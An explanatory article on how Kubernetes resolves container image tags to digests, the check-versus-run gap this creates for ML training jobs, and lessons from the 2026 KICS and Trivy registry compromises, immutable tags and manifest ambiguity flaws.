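# Image tags, digests and the gap between the container image that is checked and the one that runs

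## How a container image travels from registry to GPU node

A container image packages an application with the libraries and files it needs to run. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, starts its workloads from these images, including machine learning training jobs on GPU nodes, which are machines with graphics processors. Before a job starts, people or programs may check its image, for instance for known vulnerabilities or a signature from a trusted builder. The node then fetches an image and runs it. This may not be the image that was checked, because many job files identify the image by a readable label that can be reassigned to a different image, and the checker and the node look up the label separately.

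### The parts of an image

The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Spec*, a shared format standard for container software, defines an image as several objects. Each layer is an archive of files, and unpacking the layers in order produces the container's filesystem. A configuration object holds settings such as start-up arguments and environment variables. A manifest lists the configuration and layers of one image for one processor architecture and operating system. An optional image index lists several manifests, so that ARM and Intel machines can fetch different binaries under the same name.

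These objects refer to one another by digest, the cryptographic hash of an object's bytes. If a byte in a layer changes, the layer's digest changes. The manifest lists that digest, so the manifest's own digest changes too. The manifest's digest, a single string beginning with "sha256:", therefore identifies the exact contents of the image.

Tags exist because digests are inconvenient to type. The Open Container Initiative's distribution specification defines a tag as a human-readable identifier for a manifest, such as v1.2. A registry is a server that stores and distributes images; uploading to it is called a push, and downloading from it is called a pull. To pull an image, the client requests a manifest from a repository (a named collection of images in the registry), and the specification says it must identify that manifest by either a tag or a digest. The client then downloads the configuration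 and layers by the digests listed in the manifest, so a tag matters only in the first request.

An image signature is a cryptographic statement, made with a private key, about one digest. Cosign, the signing tool from the open-source project Sigstore, normally stores the signature in the registry, attached to the image, according to the project's *Signing Containers*.

### Resolution

A full image name has a registry host, a repository, and a tag or a digest. Most names in daily use omit some of these parts, and software fills them in. According to Kubernetes' *Images* page, a name without a host refers to Docker's public registry, and a name without a tag refers to the tag "latest". An administrator can configure a node's container software to use a different default registry, so the short name pytorch/pytorch may refer to one server on a reviewer's laptop and another on the node. If a name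 has both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to pull the image.

Resolution is the act of asking a server which digest a name stands for. "A tag always resolves to a digest", as ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard* puts it, but not always to the same one. It helps to write the dependence out:

*d* = R(*n*, *t*, *s*)

Here *n* is the name as written, *t* is the time of the request, *s* is the server that answers, and *d* is the digest it returns. The server can be the original registry, a mirror that answers in its place, or the table on a node's own disk that links names to images already there. For a tag, the digest can depend on all three arguments. For a name that contains a digest, R returns that digest or an error regardless of *t* and *s*, provided the software that pulls the image compares the hashes.

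A malicious registry can give two clients different responses in the same second. The notation can represent this by using one value of *s* for the registry as the reviewer reaches it and another for the registry as the node reaches it.

### One training job, from review to running container

Suppose a team wants to train a model on eight GPU nodes, with the image registry.example/lab/train:v1.2.

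The build machine pushes the layers first and the manifest last, under the tag v1.2. A release engineer then signs the image. If the engineer gives Cosign the tag, Cosign has to resolve it to a digest, *d*(sign) = R(*n*, *t*(sign), *s*(sign)), and the tag may have moved since the push. Sigstore's *cosign sign* manual tells users to give the digest instead, "so that you actually sign what you think you're signing".

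Next, a reviewer checks the job file, which names the image in its pod template, the part from which Kubernetes makes pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs and consists of one or more containers on one node. The sample Job in Kubernetes' *Pods* page names its image as busybox:1.28, a tag, which does not fix which image will run. A reviewer who only reads the file approves that string, while one who also scans or opens the image must first resolve the string to a digest, *d*(review) = R(*n*, *t*(review), *s*(review)).

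For training jobs, the file a user submits may not contain the image string at all. In Kubeflow Trainer, a system for running distributed training on Kubernetes, the platform administrator defines a TrainingRuntime, which includes the container images, and the user submits a TrainJob, which defines the run, as KakaoCloud's *Use Kubeflow Trainer* explains. A reviewer can therefore approve the TrainJob without seeing an image name. lasy's *Kubeflow Trainer*, a set of personal notes, prints part of one such runtime. Its image is pytorch/pytorch:2.9.1-cuda12.8-cudnn9-runtime, which is identified by a very specific tag rather than a digest. According to DevOpsCube's *Kubeflow Trainer Guide*, the software then turns the TrainJob into a JobSet, a group of related Kubernetes Jobs, which create the pods.

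The team now submits the job to the API server, the front end through which users and components change the state of the cluster. The API server authenticates and authorises the request, then runs admission controllers before storing the object. Mutating controllers run first and may rewrite the object. Validating controllers then accept or reject it, and a single rejection ends the request.

An admission controller also receives the image as a name. Kubernetes includes a controller called ImagePolicyWebhook, off by default, that passes the decision to an outside service. The message to that service contains the image string as written in the pod ("myrepo/myimage:v1" in the documentation's example) and none of the image's content. A service that bases its decision on the content has to resolve the name itself, which gives *d*(admit) = R(*n*, *t*(admit), *s*(admit)). The API server can also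 cache an approval, for 50 seconds in the sample configuration, so a pod may be admitted without the service resolving the name. Unless a mutating controller writes a digest into the object, the API server then stores the tag without the digest that the service checked.

Admission happens more than once for the same job. The Job controller, which Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* page places among the cluster's central components, watches for Job objects and creates pods to run them. Creating a pod requires a request to the API server, so each of the eight pods goes through admission too. The scheduler then picks a node for each pod. By default it handles pods individually, so the eight workers may start at different times.

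On each node an agent called the kubelet takes over. It directs the container runtime, the software that downloads, unpacks and starts images (containerd and CRI-O are two examples). The pod's pull policy governs whether this involves a registry:

- Always: at every container start the runtime asks the registry for the tag's current digest, and downloads only the layers it lacks.
- IfNotPresent: the node uses its own copy if it has one, and pulls otherwise.
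- Never: the node uses its own copy, and the container fails to start if there is none.

Kubernetes fills in a policy when the file has none, by rules that depend on how the file names the image.

This resolution decides what runs. For node *i*, it is *d*(*i*) = R(*n*, *t*(*i*), *s*(*i*)), where *s*(*i*) is the registry or a mirror if the node pulls the image, and the table on the node's disk if it does not. Kubernetes says nodes make these decisions "in isolation", and warns that a tag which changes at the registry can leave a mix of pods running old and new code. In a training job, eight workers on one model could then be running, say, two versions of the training code.

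In the worst case, a single image tag is resolved nineteen times before training begins: once by the signer, once by the reviewer, once when the Job is admitted, eight times when its pods are admitted and eight times on the nodes. Nothing in Kubernetes compares the results. Under the `Always` pull policy, each restart of a crashed container adds another resolution, and replacing a pod from a failed node adds two, one at admission and one on the replacement pod's node.

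Static pods do not follow this path. The kubelet supervises them directly, without the API server, so an admission controller cannot stop them from starting. Clusters use them mainly to run their own central components. The image name *n* can also change after a pod is created, because the image is one of the few fields that Kubernetes lets a user edit on an existing pod. The name in the pod may therefore differ from the one a reviewer saw in the job file.

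### Time of check and time of use

The time of check is when a signer, reviewer or admission controller resolves the image name to judge the image. The time of use is when the node resolves the name to start the container. Security engineers call the weakness that can arise between the two a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race condition. MITRE, an American research organisation, lists it in its catalogue of software weaknesses as *CWE-367*, in which a product checks a resource before using it, but the resource can change in between and invalidate the check.

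In MITRE's example, a program with administrator rights calls one function to check whether a user may write to a file, and a second function to open it. Both functions take a filename, which may lead to a different file by the second call. A file handle would prevent this because it refers to a file that is already open. A tag is like the filename. A digest is like the handle but stricter, because it also fixes the contents, which can still change in an open file. MITRE also lists a related weakness, "Symbolic Name not Mapping to Correct Object", whose title fits tags almost exactly.

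Iradier (2020), in *Attack of the mutant tags!*, applied the idea to Kubernetes, where the image a scanner examines at admission may differ from the image the node later pulls. Iradier estimates that a scan takes from a few seconds to a few minutes, and scheduling adds to that time. The article appeared on the blog of Sysdig, which offers an admission controller as the remedy, so it may overstate the urgency to promote the product. But Kubernetes' own documentation confirms the mechanism, since the runtime resolves the tag on the node, after admission.

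In terms of the function, the check holds good for the running container when

R(*n*(check), *t*(check), *s*(check)) = R(*n*(use), *t*(use), *s*(use))

and Iradier's case is the one where only *t* differs. It is tempting to think that this is the whole problem, and that a faster check would shrink it. MITRE does suggest shortening the interval where nothing better is possible, and concedes that this fixes nothing. With images it helps even less than with files. Take a node that pulled v1.2 on Monday and kept it. The publisher moves the tag on Wednesday, the reviewer approves the new image on Friday, and a minute later the node, under IfNotPresent, starts Monday's image. The tag did not change between the check and the use. The reviewer and the node put the same question to different servers. This is why "time-of-check gap" has to cover a difference in path as well as an interval.

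### Who can cause a difference

An outsider with a publisher's stolen credentials can push a different manifest under an existing tag. The registry still works correctly, returning the old manifest for requests made before the push and the new one for requests made after it.

The operator of a registry, or of a proxy in front of it, can choose which manifest to return for a tag. The distribution specification describes a use case in which a container engine pulls library/ubuntu:latest from an untrusted registry and compares each layer with the digest in the manifest. This comparison detects an altered layer but not a substituted manifest, because the manifest comes from the same registry and can list matching digests for its own layers. If the engine had pulled the image by digest, it could also have hashed the manifest and compared the result with that digest.

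Jobs on a node share its stored images, so a job can start a copy that another user's job left there under the same name. Sharing also creates a secrecy risk. According to the Kubernetes documentation, any user's pod can run another user's private image already on the node by knowing its name, unless the AlwaysPullImages admission controller is used to force the pull policy to Always. Newer versions of Kubernetes check a pod's registry credentials even for an image already on the node, if pulling that image requires credentials. This check controls who may use the copy but does not verify that the tag still points to it.

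Someone with root access (full administrator rights) on the node can alter the table of names, the runtime's registry settings or the unpacked files. A digest in the job file does not prevent this, because they also control the software that would compare the hashes.

Honest mistakes and routine work produce the same differences. A developer rebuilds an image and pushes it under the old tag, or a mirror serves an outdated answer. Many publishers move tags on purpose so that everyone who pulls 2.0 gets its latest fixes. Nobody can tell from the digests alone which of these happened, or whether anyone meant harm. In an example from Iradier, one developer pulls an application's "latest" tag and gets version 1.1, and a colleague who pulls it a couple of hours later gets 1.2. When the team deploys to production the following week, the tag points to 2.0, which expects a different configuration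 file, and the application crashes.

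## How a tag is made to point at a different image

An ordinary push can repoint a tag, provided the account has permission to upload to the repository. The image name and the registry stay the same, so the time *t* is the only argument of R(*n*, *t*, *s*) that changes.

### What a push does

Once the registry has the layers and configuration, the client sends the manifest in a request whose address ends in a tag or a digest. If the address ends in a tag, the registry stores the manifest under its digest and records that the tag points to that digest. If the tag already exists, the new record replaces the old one. Suppose lab/train:v1.2 points to digest A and a developer pushes an image with digest B under the same tag. The tag then resolves to B, and A stays in the registry without a tag.

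A client that pulls v1.2 the next day receives no notice that the tag has moved. The standard request for listing tags returns only names, without dates or earlier digests, so a client can detect the move only if it recorded the old digest.

Pushing a new image to an existing tag leaves the old image intact because the registry stores every object under its own digest. Anyone who knows the old image's digest can still pull it, until someone deletes it or an automatic clean-up removes untagged images. The publisher can also undo a bad push by pointing the tag back at the old image.

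Registries let publishers point a tag at a different image because ordinary releases need it. *Docker Hub Immutable Tags* (Mikhalev, 2026) includes the workflow that publishes a public image containing kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. The workflow runs on every change to the main branch, on every release, once a week and on demand. Builds of the main branch take the tags latest and edge, so those tags move at least weekly. Release 2.2.0 gets the tags 2.2.0, 2.2 and 2, and the shorter two are meant to move when the next release in their series comes out. Without movable tags, every user would have to edit their files for every patch. Because ordinary releases move tags, a registry can't treat a repointed tag as a sign of an attack.

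### The KICS images of 22 April 2026

KICS is a free scanner from the security company Checkmarx that looks for security mistakes in infrastructure configuration files, including Kubernetes files. Its repository on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, had been pulled over five million times, according to Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools*. On 22 April 2026 an attacker logged in with valid Checkmarx publisher credentials and pushed malicious images to the repository. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that the attacker overwrote five existing tags (latest, alpine, debian, v2.1.20 and v2.1.20-debian) and created two new ones (v2.1.21 and v2.1.21-debian). Any tool that automatically updates to the highest version number would have pulled a malicious image through the new tags.

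The seven tags pointed to three image indexes. The tags alpine, v2.1.20 and v2.1.21 shared one, the three Debian tags shared another, and latest had its own. Each index listed one manifest for Intel-type processors and one for ARM, so Docker's list has nine malicious digests, three for the indexes and six for the manifests. The incident bulletin from Checkmarx (2026) lists fifteen, including those nine, so a search for leftover copies should use the longer list.

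The malicious program still worked as a scanner, so a team that tried the image before approving it would have seen it scan normally. But the program also encrypted the scan results and sent them to a server under a domain name resembling Checkmarx's. Because KICS reads configuration files, its results often contain passwords, names of cloud resources and details of the internal network.

Docker monitors some repositories, and the new image triggered a review within about half an hour of the push. The reviewers found no matching release in the KICS source project. The image's provenance, a record of its source and build, listed an unfamiliar source repository created the day before. The timing of the push didn't fit Checkmarx's normal publishing either. Docker attributes the detection to the combination of these signals. An attacker could leave out the provenance record, so that signal may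 be missing next time.

Docker then quarantined the repository, disabled the malicious digests and suspended the publisher account. It restored the repository so that pulls again returned the legitimate image of 3 March, and notified the few users whose pulls appeared in its records. This clean-up was also a repointing, which was possible because the attacker's push had left the old image in storage. It did not remove copies of the malicious image that caches and other machines had already downloaded.

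Accounts of the incident differ on how long the malicious images were live. Checkmarx dates them from 12:31:35 to 12:59:46 UTC, a little over 28 minutes. Docker's account is consistent with this, putting the push at approximately 12:35 and the review at most about half an hour later. The abstract of a WeAreDevelopers conference talk, *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, says the payload was live for 83 minutes before Docker caught it. The speaker, Khushboo Verma, works at Cloudflare and is a Docker Captain, a title Docker gives to experts in its user community.

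According to Checkmarx's bulletin, a malicious version of the company's GitHub Action, a reusable step for automated builds, was exposed for 83 and a half minutes, from 14:17:59 to 15:41:31 UTC. The Docker image was exposed for 28 minutes. Fixed Intel's *New Checkmarx supply-chain breach affects KICS analysis tool*, a copy of an article from the news site BleepingComputer, gives the GitHub Action's times for the Docker image, which is probably how the confusion between the two began.

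Checkmarx also said in the bulletin that the malicious artifacts "did not override previously published, known safe versions", which could mislead a user who relies on tags. The statement is true only of digests, which the old images kept. Version v2.1.20 had already been published, but its tag pointed to malware during those 28 minutes, and Checkmarx's own list of malicious tags includes it. Choosing v2.1.20 over latest therefore did not make a user safer.

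The damage may have spread later the same day, when attackers published a malicious version of the command-line program for Bitwarden, a password manager. McCarthy (2026), in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, says the Bitwarden compromise began when Dependabot, a tool that updates dependencies automatically, pulled the malicious KICS image at Bitwarden. Robert cites Bitwarden's statement, which blames the Checkmarx GitHub Action. Bitwarden's account is more likely because the company has the logs, so the link to the image remains doubtful.

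### Trivy, a month earlier

Checkmarx traces its breach to an attack on Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. Checkmarx says attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter its GitHub repositories on 19 March, then used cached credentials to publish the April images. McCarthy says Checkmarx never fully revoked the attackers' credentials after March. Aqua had made a similar mistake after an earlier incident. According to the Trivy maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of revoking them all at once, which may have let the attacker use an old token to steal new ones.

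In the Trivy attack the tag latest changed hands several times. The dates below combine the advisory with Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), and all times are UTC:

- 19 March, 18:24: a malicious version 0.69.4 reaches Docker Hub through Aqua's own release system, under the tags 0.69.4 and latest.
- 20 March, 03:26: after Aqua's first clean-up, the attackers point latest at malicious content again.
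- 22 March, 15:43: the attackers begin publishing 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, which they push straight to Docker Hub with separately stolen credentials. The tag latest moves with them.
- 23 March, about 01:40: the exposure ends. Aqua removes both versions and returns latest to 0.69.3.

The advisory's table of exposure windows leaves a gap for the image from about 21:42 on 19 March to 15:43 on 22 March. Someone who pulled latest on 20 March might therefore think they were unaffected. Docker counts every pull of latest between 18:24 on 19 March and 01:36 on 23 March as possibly affected. Its longer window is the one to use, because Docker runs the registry and recorded the tag's move on 20 March.

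Existing version tags were less affected than in the KICS attack. Burckhardt (2026), writing for the security company Socket, found no evidence that anyone had modified images up to 0.69.3 after publication. The attackers used new version numbers and relied on the `latest` tag to deliver their images. Versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 had no corresponding source release.

The pushes used Aqua's credentials, so they looked like Aqua's normal activity to Docker Hub. Scanning the image would probably not have helped either, because vulnerability scanners look for known flaws in known software. According to Docker, nothing in this image would have caused a scanner to flag it. Closing the time-of-check gap helps only if the check can detect a bad image, so a cluster could have scanned the malicious Trivy image at admission, run exactly that image, and still lost its credentials.

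### The Docker Hub token flaw

In both incidents the attackers first had to steal something. A flaw in Docker Hub itself, CVE-2026-105445, could have given them a publisher's access without any theft. Docker Hub lets a user convert a personal account into an organisation, an account that several people can share, but the user must name an existing account as its owner. *Docker Hub Security Advisory* (Lechner, 2026) explains that from 26 August 2024 the conversion also reassigned the old account's access tokens to that owner. An access token is a secret string that a program uses instead of a password to log in to the registry. Docker Hub didn't change the secret when it reassigned a token, so whoever had created the token could then act as the new owner. Docker Hub neither asked the new owner for consent nor notified them.

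Within the token's permissions, its holder could pull, push and delete images, and so repoint tags, in the owner's repositories and those of organisations the owner had access to. The token did not give access to the Docker Hub website or allow password changes. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Peter Molnar and Krisztian Hozak reported it on 30 September 2026, and Docker fixed it in less than four hours. Docker published the advisory on 12 October. Because the flaw was in a hosted service, users had no software version to check or update to install.

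Docker found no evidence of exploitation. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw That Let One User Push Images* (2026), the company reviewed every conversion in the two years and examined about 304,000 pushes made with transferred tokens. All of them went to repositories of the converted organisation or of its named owner. An attacker would also have pushed to the named owner's repositories, so this alone proves little. Stronger evidence is that one person or team controlled both accounts in the great majority of cases. Where Docker couldn't establish this, it inspected the riskiest public images and found no signs of malware or tampering. Large-scale exploitation therefore looks unlikely, though a few undetected cases among lower-risk or private images are harder to rule out.

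### Immutable tags

Tag immutability is a registry setting that refuses a push if the tag already points to a different image. The client gets an error and the tag stays where it was. The large registries all offer some form of it, but as of 2025 the forms differed considerably:

- **Docker Hub** let the owner of a repository protect all tags or only those whose names match a pattern.
- **Amazon ECR** applied the rule to a whole repository and in 2025 added filters that exempt chosen tags, such as latest. A user with the right to delete images could delete a protected tag and push another image under the same name.
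- **Google Artifact Registry** applied it to every tag in a repository, with no exemptions, and also refused to delete tagged images. A publisher who wanted a moving latest needed a second repository.
- **Azure Container Registry** had locks instead of a standing rule. Someone had to lock each tag, image or repository, with separate switches for writing and deleting, so a new tag stayed movable until then.
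- **Harbor**, open-source registry software that organisations run themselves, let a project's administrators write rules with patterns for repositories and tags. A protected tag could be neither overwritten nor deleted.

In each of these registries, an account with sufficient administrative rights could lift the protection. Vendors often change these settings, and the behavior most worth testing is whether deleting a protected tag frees its name for reuse. An operator can push a throwaway image under a protected tag, try to delete the tag, and then try to push a different image under the same name. If the second push succeeds, anyone with both push and delete rights can repoint the tag by deleting it and pushing again.

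In the Trivy attack, the attackers also targeted trivy-action, a GitHub Action that runs the scanner. Users select its version with a tag in the source repository, and this tag works much like an image tag. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags to malicious code. The remaining tag, 0.35.0, stayed in place because Aqua had turned on GitHub's immutable releases on 4 March, before publishing that version.

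The same feature then made the repair harder. GitHub came to treat the hijacked tags as immutable releases, so the maintainers could not reuse the names after deleting the tags. They published replacements with a "v" added to the start of each name, and users of the old names had to edit their files. Three of the versions were still missing when the advisory was last updated on 30 March.

### A release that stopped halfway

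Mikhalev's workflow for publishing his kubectl image ran into the rule with no attacker involved. He had made three kinds of tag immutable on Docker Hub: version numbers, tags that name the source commit (one saved state of the code), and tags that name the kubectl version inside. On 26 September 2026 the workflow built the release commit from the main branch and published the image under a commit tag. Minutes later the release started a second run, which built the same commit again. The second image had a different digest, as rebuilt images usually do, and the workflow tried to push it under the same commit tag.

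Docker Hub correctly refused, but the new image was already public. The build software sends the manifest once for each tag, and Docker Hub had accepted five tags before the refusal: the full version, the same version with a "v", the minor version, the major version and the kubectl version. The refusal made the push step fail, so the workflow skipped every later step, including those that would have signed the image, attached a record of its build and scanned it for vulnerabilities.

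Release 2.2 was available without a signature from 15:04 UTC. A cluster that requires a signature would have rejected it, and any other cluster would have run it unscanned. The kubectl tag was also immutable, so it will keep pointing to the unsigned build unless Mikhalev removes his immutability rule. Mikhalev, who published the account in November, writes that nobody will ever be able to verify that image. A publisher can still sign a digest later, but a signature added by hand wouldn't show that the release workflow had built the image.

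His first fix was to stop release runs from pushing a commit tag, and to push the kubectl tag only if Docker Hub did not already have it. Five weeks later the workflow published another unsigned image, this time without a tag clash. The underlying fault was that the workflow made the image public before signing it. Even in a successful run, the tag briefly resolves to an unsigned image. A safer workflow would push the manifest by digest alone, sign and scan it, and add the tags last. If signing or scanning failed, the image would remain in the registry, but no tag would point to it.

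### What a stolen credential can still do

If Checkmarx had made its version tags immutable before April and left latest, alpine and debian movable, as their purpose requires, Docker Hub would have refused the pushes to v2.1.20 and v2.1.20-debian. It would have accepted the other five, because three of those tags were exempt and two did not exist yet. The same rule would not have blocked any Docker Hub pushes in the Trivy attack, because the attackers used only new version numbers and latest. Immutability protects people who already rely on a published version, but not those who follow the newest one. If an attacker is the first to use a version number, immutability may also keep that tag pointing at the malicious image.

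The protection also depends on who can switch it off. If the credentials that push images can also change the repository's settings or delete tags, someone who steals them can turn off the rule or delete the tag before pushing. The rule is more effective if the publisher gives the build system a token that can only push. Users of someone else's image have to trust the publisher on this, because a normal pull doesn't show whether a rule protects the tag. They don't depend on the rule if they refer to the image by digest.

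Finally, the registry software that enforces the rule can have flaws. In November 2026 Red Hat fixed two critical ones in Quay, its registry product. One of them let attackers read and overwrite every private image in a registry, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw Lets Attackers Read and Overwrite All Private* (2026).

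## What a digest fixes and what it leaves open

A digest in the job file protects against moved tags, but it only fixes a string of bytes. One digest can cover several images, in which case the node still has to choose between them. A digest also doesn't show whether an image contains malware.

### The chain of hashes

A digest consists of the name of a hash algorithm, a colon and the hash, according to the documentation of peryx, a registry server. The algorithm is usually SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters. A small change to the input gives an unrelated hash. Changing "hello" to "Hello", for example, changes the first eight characters from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. An attacker would need about 2^256 attempts to make a file that matches an existing digest by trial and error.

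Take a small version of the training image. It has a base layer L1, a layer L2 with the team's code, and a configuration C. The manifest M combines these for x86 processors, the Intel-type chips in most servers. A second manifest, N, describes an Arm image, and the index X lists both manifests. Writing H for SHA-256, and small letters for digests:

*a* = H(L1) and *b* = H(L2)

*c* = H(C), where C contains the hashes of the uncompressed layers

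*m* = H(M), where M contains *a*, *b* and *c*

*x* = H(X), where X contains *m* and *n*, the digest of N

Registries usually store layers compressed, so the manifest lists the hashes of the compressed archives, and the configuration lists those of the uncompressed archives. Suppose a developer changes the learning rate in the training script from 0.1 to 0.2, which alters one byte, and then rebuilds only the x86 image. Everything else stays the same, including the timestamps.

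| Object | What changes in its bytes | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Base layer L1 | Nothing | Same |
| Code layer L2 | One byte of the script, and so the compressed archive | New |
| Configuration C | The hash of L2's contents | New |
| x86 manifest M | The digests of L2 and C | New |
| Arm manifest N | Nothing | Same |
| Index X | The digest of M | New |

The change moves up the chain and never sideways, which is why a node that already has the base layer can keep it.

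Two images with different digests may behave in exactly the same way. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) rebuilt the official Docker Hub image for the Go programming language from its build instructions. Three of the five layers matched the published ones, including the 60-megabyte layer with the Go tools. The other two differed in timestamps and other metadata. One of these was 124 bytes in the rebuilt image and 126 bytes on Docker Hub. The configurations differed too, so the two manifests have different digests even though the Go tools are identical.

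### What the client recomputes

When a client pulls the index by its digest *x*, it works down the chain:

1. It requests *x*, hashes the bytes that arrive and stops if the result is not *x*.
2. It finds the entry for its own type of machine in the index, requests that manifest by digest and hashes the response.
3. It downloads the configuration and any missing layers, and compares each with its digest in the manifest.
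4. While unpacking, runtimes such as containerd also compare each uncompressed layer with the hash in the configuration.

Every comparison depends on the first, and the registry can't change *x* because it came from the job file. A pull by tag has no expected digest to start from. In a Rust client library documented on Docs.rs, one function compares the content with an expected digest if it is given one. Otherwise it hashes whatever arrived and returns the result, which is useful for a log but can't reveal a substitution.

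Clients have got these checks wrong. *Properly verify manifests and layer digests on pull*, an old change to Docker's code preserved by Co-op Cloud, fixed two mistakes. Docker had compared the manifest with the digest the registry supplied, but not with the one the user typed. It had also checked the layers against their digests, but treated a mismatch as a fault in an experimental signing feature. According to the change's description, this left Docker open to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone on the network alters the traffic. After the change, Docker cancelled a pull if the manifest didn't match the digest the user had typed.

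All these comparisons belong to the download, and a node that already has the image may skip them.

### A tag beside the digest

People can't tell from a digest's 64 hexadecimal characters whether a job uses version 1.2 or 1.3, so many teams keep the tag in front of the digest, as in `lab/train:v1.2@sha256:…`. The client still pulls by digest alone, because a manifest request has room for only one identifier. In the code of Spack, a package manager for supercomputers, the request uses the digest if there is one and the tag otherwise.

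When an image name has both a tag and a digest, the tag works only as a comment, as iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* explains. The tag can therefore be wrong, for example if someone puts the digest of an old, vulnerable build after the tag of the newest release. A reviewer who read only the tag would approve that name, and the job would start without a warning.

A reviewer can check that a tag and digest match by resolving the tag separately. jvt.me's *Checking the digest for a Docker image, using crane* (2025) shows how to do this with crane, a Google command-line tool that prints the digest a tag currently points to. A match is reassuring, but a mismatch may only mean that the publisher has moved the tag since the team wrote the file, so the check works best on release tags that never move.

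### One digest for two kinds of GPU host

A cluster might have four x86 GPU hosts and four newer ones with Arm processors, such as Nvidia's Grace chips. A training job runs one worker on each host, and its file contains the index digest *x*. All eight hosts receive the same index, but the x86 hosts pick manifest M from it and the Arm hosts pick manifest N.

In the notation used so far, R returns *x* for every node, so the check and the use agree. A second step, *m* = P(*x*, *a*), then selects the manifest that the node runs, where *a* is now the node's architecture. The image that was tested can therefore differ from the one that runs, even though no tag has moved and every hash is correct. For example, a reviewer who pulls *x* and tries the image out on an Arm laptop tests N, while the x86 nodes run M, which the reviewer has never opened.

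The two images usually come from the same source code, but the format doesn't require it. A publisher could build the images listed in an index on different days, with different library versions, or put malware in one of them. The architecture labels are also the publisher's claims. In the copy of the image specification kept by Debian, a Linux distribution, an entry that points to a manifest "SHOULD" include its platform, which in standards means recommended but not required.

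Docker's *Image digests* says that a digest ensures "the exact same image is pulled every time", and Kubernetes says it always runs the same code for the same name and digest. Both statements are correct for the digest of a single manifest, but for the digest of an index they hold only among machines that pick the same entry from it.

The team can instead pin *m* and *n* separately, using one job template for the x86 hosts and one for the Arm hosts. This fixes exactly what each host runs, but the team has to maintain a second template. Many teams will never face this choice, because most tags probably cover a single architecture. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) resolved about 6.4 million Docker Hub tags to 7.4 million architecture-specific images, or about 1.16 per tag.

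A signature on the index covers *m* and *n*, so nobody can replace either image without breaking the signature. But it doesn't show that the signer scanned, tested or even looked at both images. A build system may sign the index automatically after scanning only the x86 image.

A signature on the index can also be hard to find from an image manifest. An index lists the hashes of its manifests, but the manifests don't refer back to it, so a tool that has only *m* cannot work out which indexes contain it. The tool will find no signature attached to *m* unless someone signed that manifest too. Cosign's recursive option signs the index and every image in it. If only the images are signed, an attacker could publish a new index that combines the genuine, signed x86 image with a malicious Arm one, and a check that examined only the x86 entry would pass.

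### The same bytes read in two ways

In November 2021, specification maintainers and software vendors disclosed a flaw that undermined even a single digest. A client needs to know whether a document from the registry is a manifest or an index, but it can't tell from the address because registries serve both in the same way. The distribution specification, a copy of which is in Tangled's *Rust implementation of OCI Distribution Spec with granular access control*, even counts an index as a type of manifest. Under version 1.0.0 of the specification, the client relied on the Content-Type header, which gives the format of the file a web server is sending. The header isn't part of the file, so the file's digest doesn't cover it.

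A manifest has a field called "layers", an index has one called "manifests", and a single document could contain both. Depending on the Content-Type header sent with the document, a client would either treat it as a manifest and unpack the layers, or treat the same bytes as an index and follow the list to a different image. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records this flaw as CVE-2021-41190.

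An admission check could therefore approve one image while the node ran the other. The two digests would match, and a signature on the digest would be valid for both images. But an attacker couldn't make someone else's published image ambiguous, because adding a second field to its manifest would change the digest. The victim had to approve a document that was ambiguous from the start, and the header then had to change between two pulls. This may be why Red Hat's *CVE-2021-41190 opencontainers* (2021) rates the severity as low.

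| Specification or software | Affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OCI distribution specification | 1.0.0 and earlier | 1.0.1 |
| OCI image specification | 1.0.1 and earlier | 1.0.2 |
| Docker Engine | before 20.10.11 | 20.10.11 |
| containerd | before 1.4.12, and 1.5.0 to 1.5.7 | 1.4.12 and 1.5.8 |

Red Hat's page is inconsistent about which version of the image specification is fixed. One field lists 1.0.1 as the fixed version, but the description below it lists 1.0.1 as affected, as does NVD.

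The remedy was to put the type inside the hashed bytes. Manifests and indexes can contain a mediaType field, and the revised distribution specification requires its value to match the Content-Type header on every push and pull. A client can then refuse a document if the header has been changed. The rule applies only where the field is present. For clients that could not update, the workaround suggested in NVD's record is to distrust the header and reject any document that combines "manifests" with either "layers" or "config". Fixes took a while to reach every product. Red Hat released its fix for Enterprise Linux 8 in November 2022, almost a year after the disclosure.

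### Pinning a bad image

The Open Container Initiative describes an image as something a user can verify by hash and trust through a signature. Checking the hash confirms that the bytes match the digest, but not that they are safe. Anyone who pinned the malicious KICS image by digest during its 28 minutes on Docker Hub would have kept requesting it after Docker restored the tags. Users of the tag would have returned to the clean image at their next pull.

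Pinning an image by digest means that the result of a scan or signature check still applies to later runs. A team that checks digest *x* today knows that next month's job will use the same bytes, as long as the team checked every image in the index that its nodes may pick. A scan covers only what the scanner could detect at the time, so the team still has to rescan old digests as new vulnerabilities are discovered.

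### Pins go stale

A pinned image gets no security fixes until someone changes the pin, and that can take years. In *Closing the Gap*, Hösl, Hofmann and Stöckle (2026) examined 11,470 Dockerfiles (the build instructions for images) at one large industrial company. Half of them had gone at least 838 days without a revision. The study did not measure digest pinning, and some of those files may belong to finished projects that need no changes, but the figure suggests how long a forgotten pin could stay in place.

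Old software also accumulates known flaws. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found an average of 1.3 vulnerabilities in software libraries published in 2025 and 3.8 in those from 2023, although six flaws in one family of Java software explain much of the 2023 figure. Every image built on a flawed base layer inherits the flaw.

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reviewed 60 publications and found conflicting advice. Some recommend pinning the base image, while others recommend a moving tag because it brings in updates. An update bot removes much of this conflict. The developer who writes jvt.me uses Renovate, a bot that adds missing digests and replaces old ones. The change of image then appears in the team's files, where a reviewer can see and undo it.

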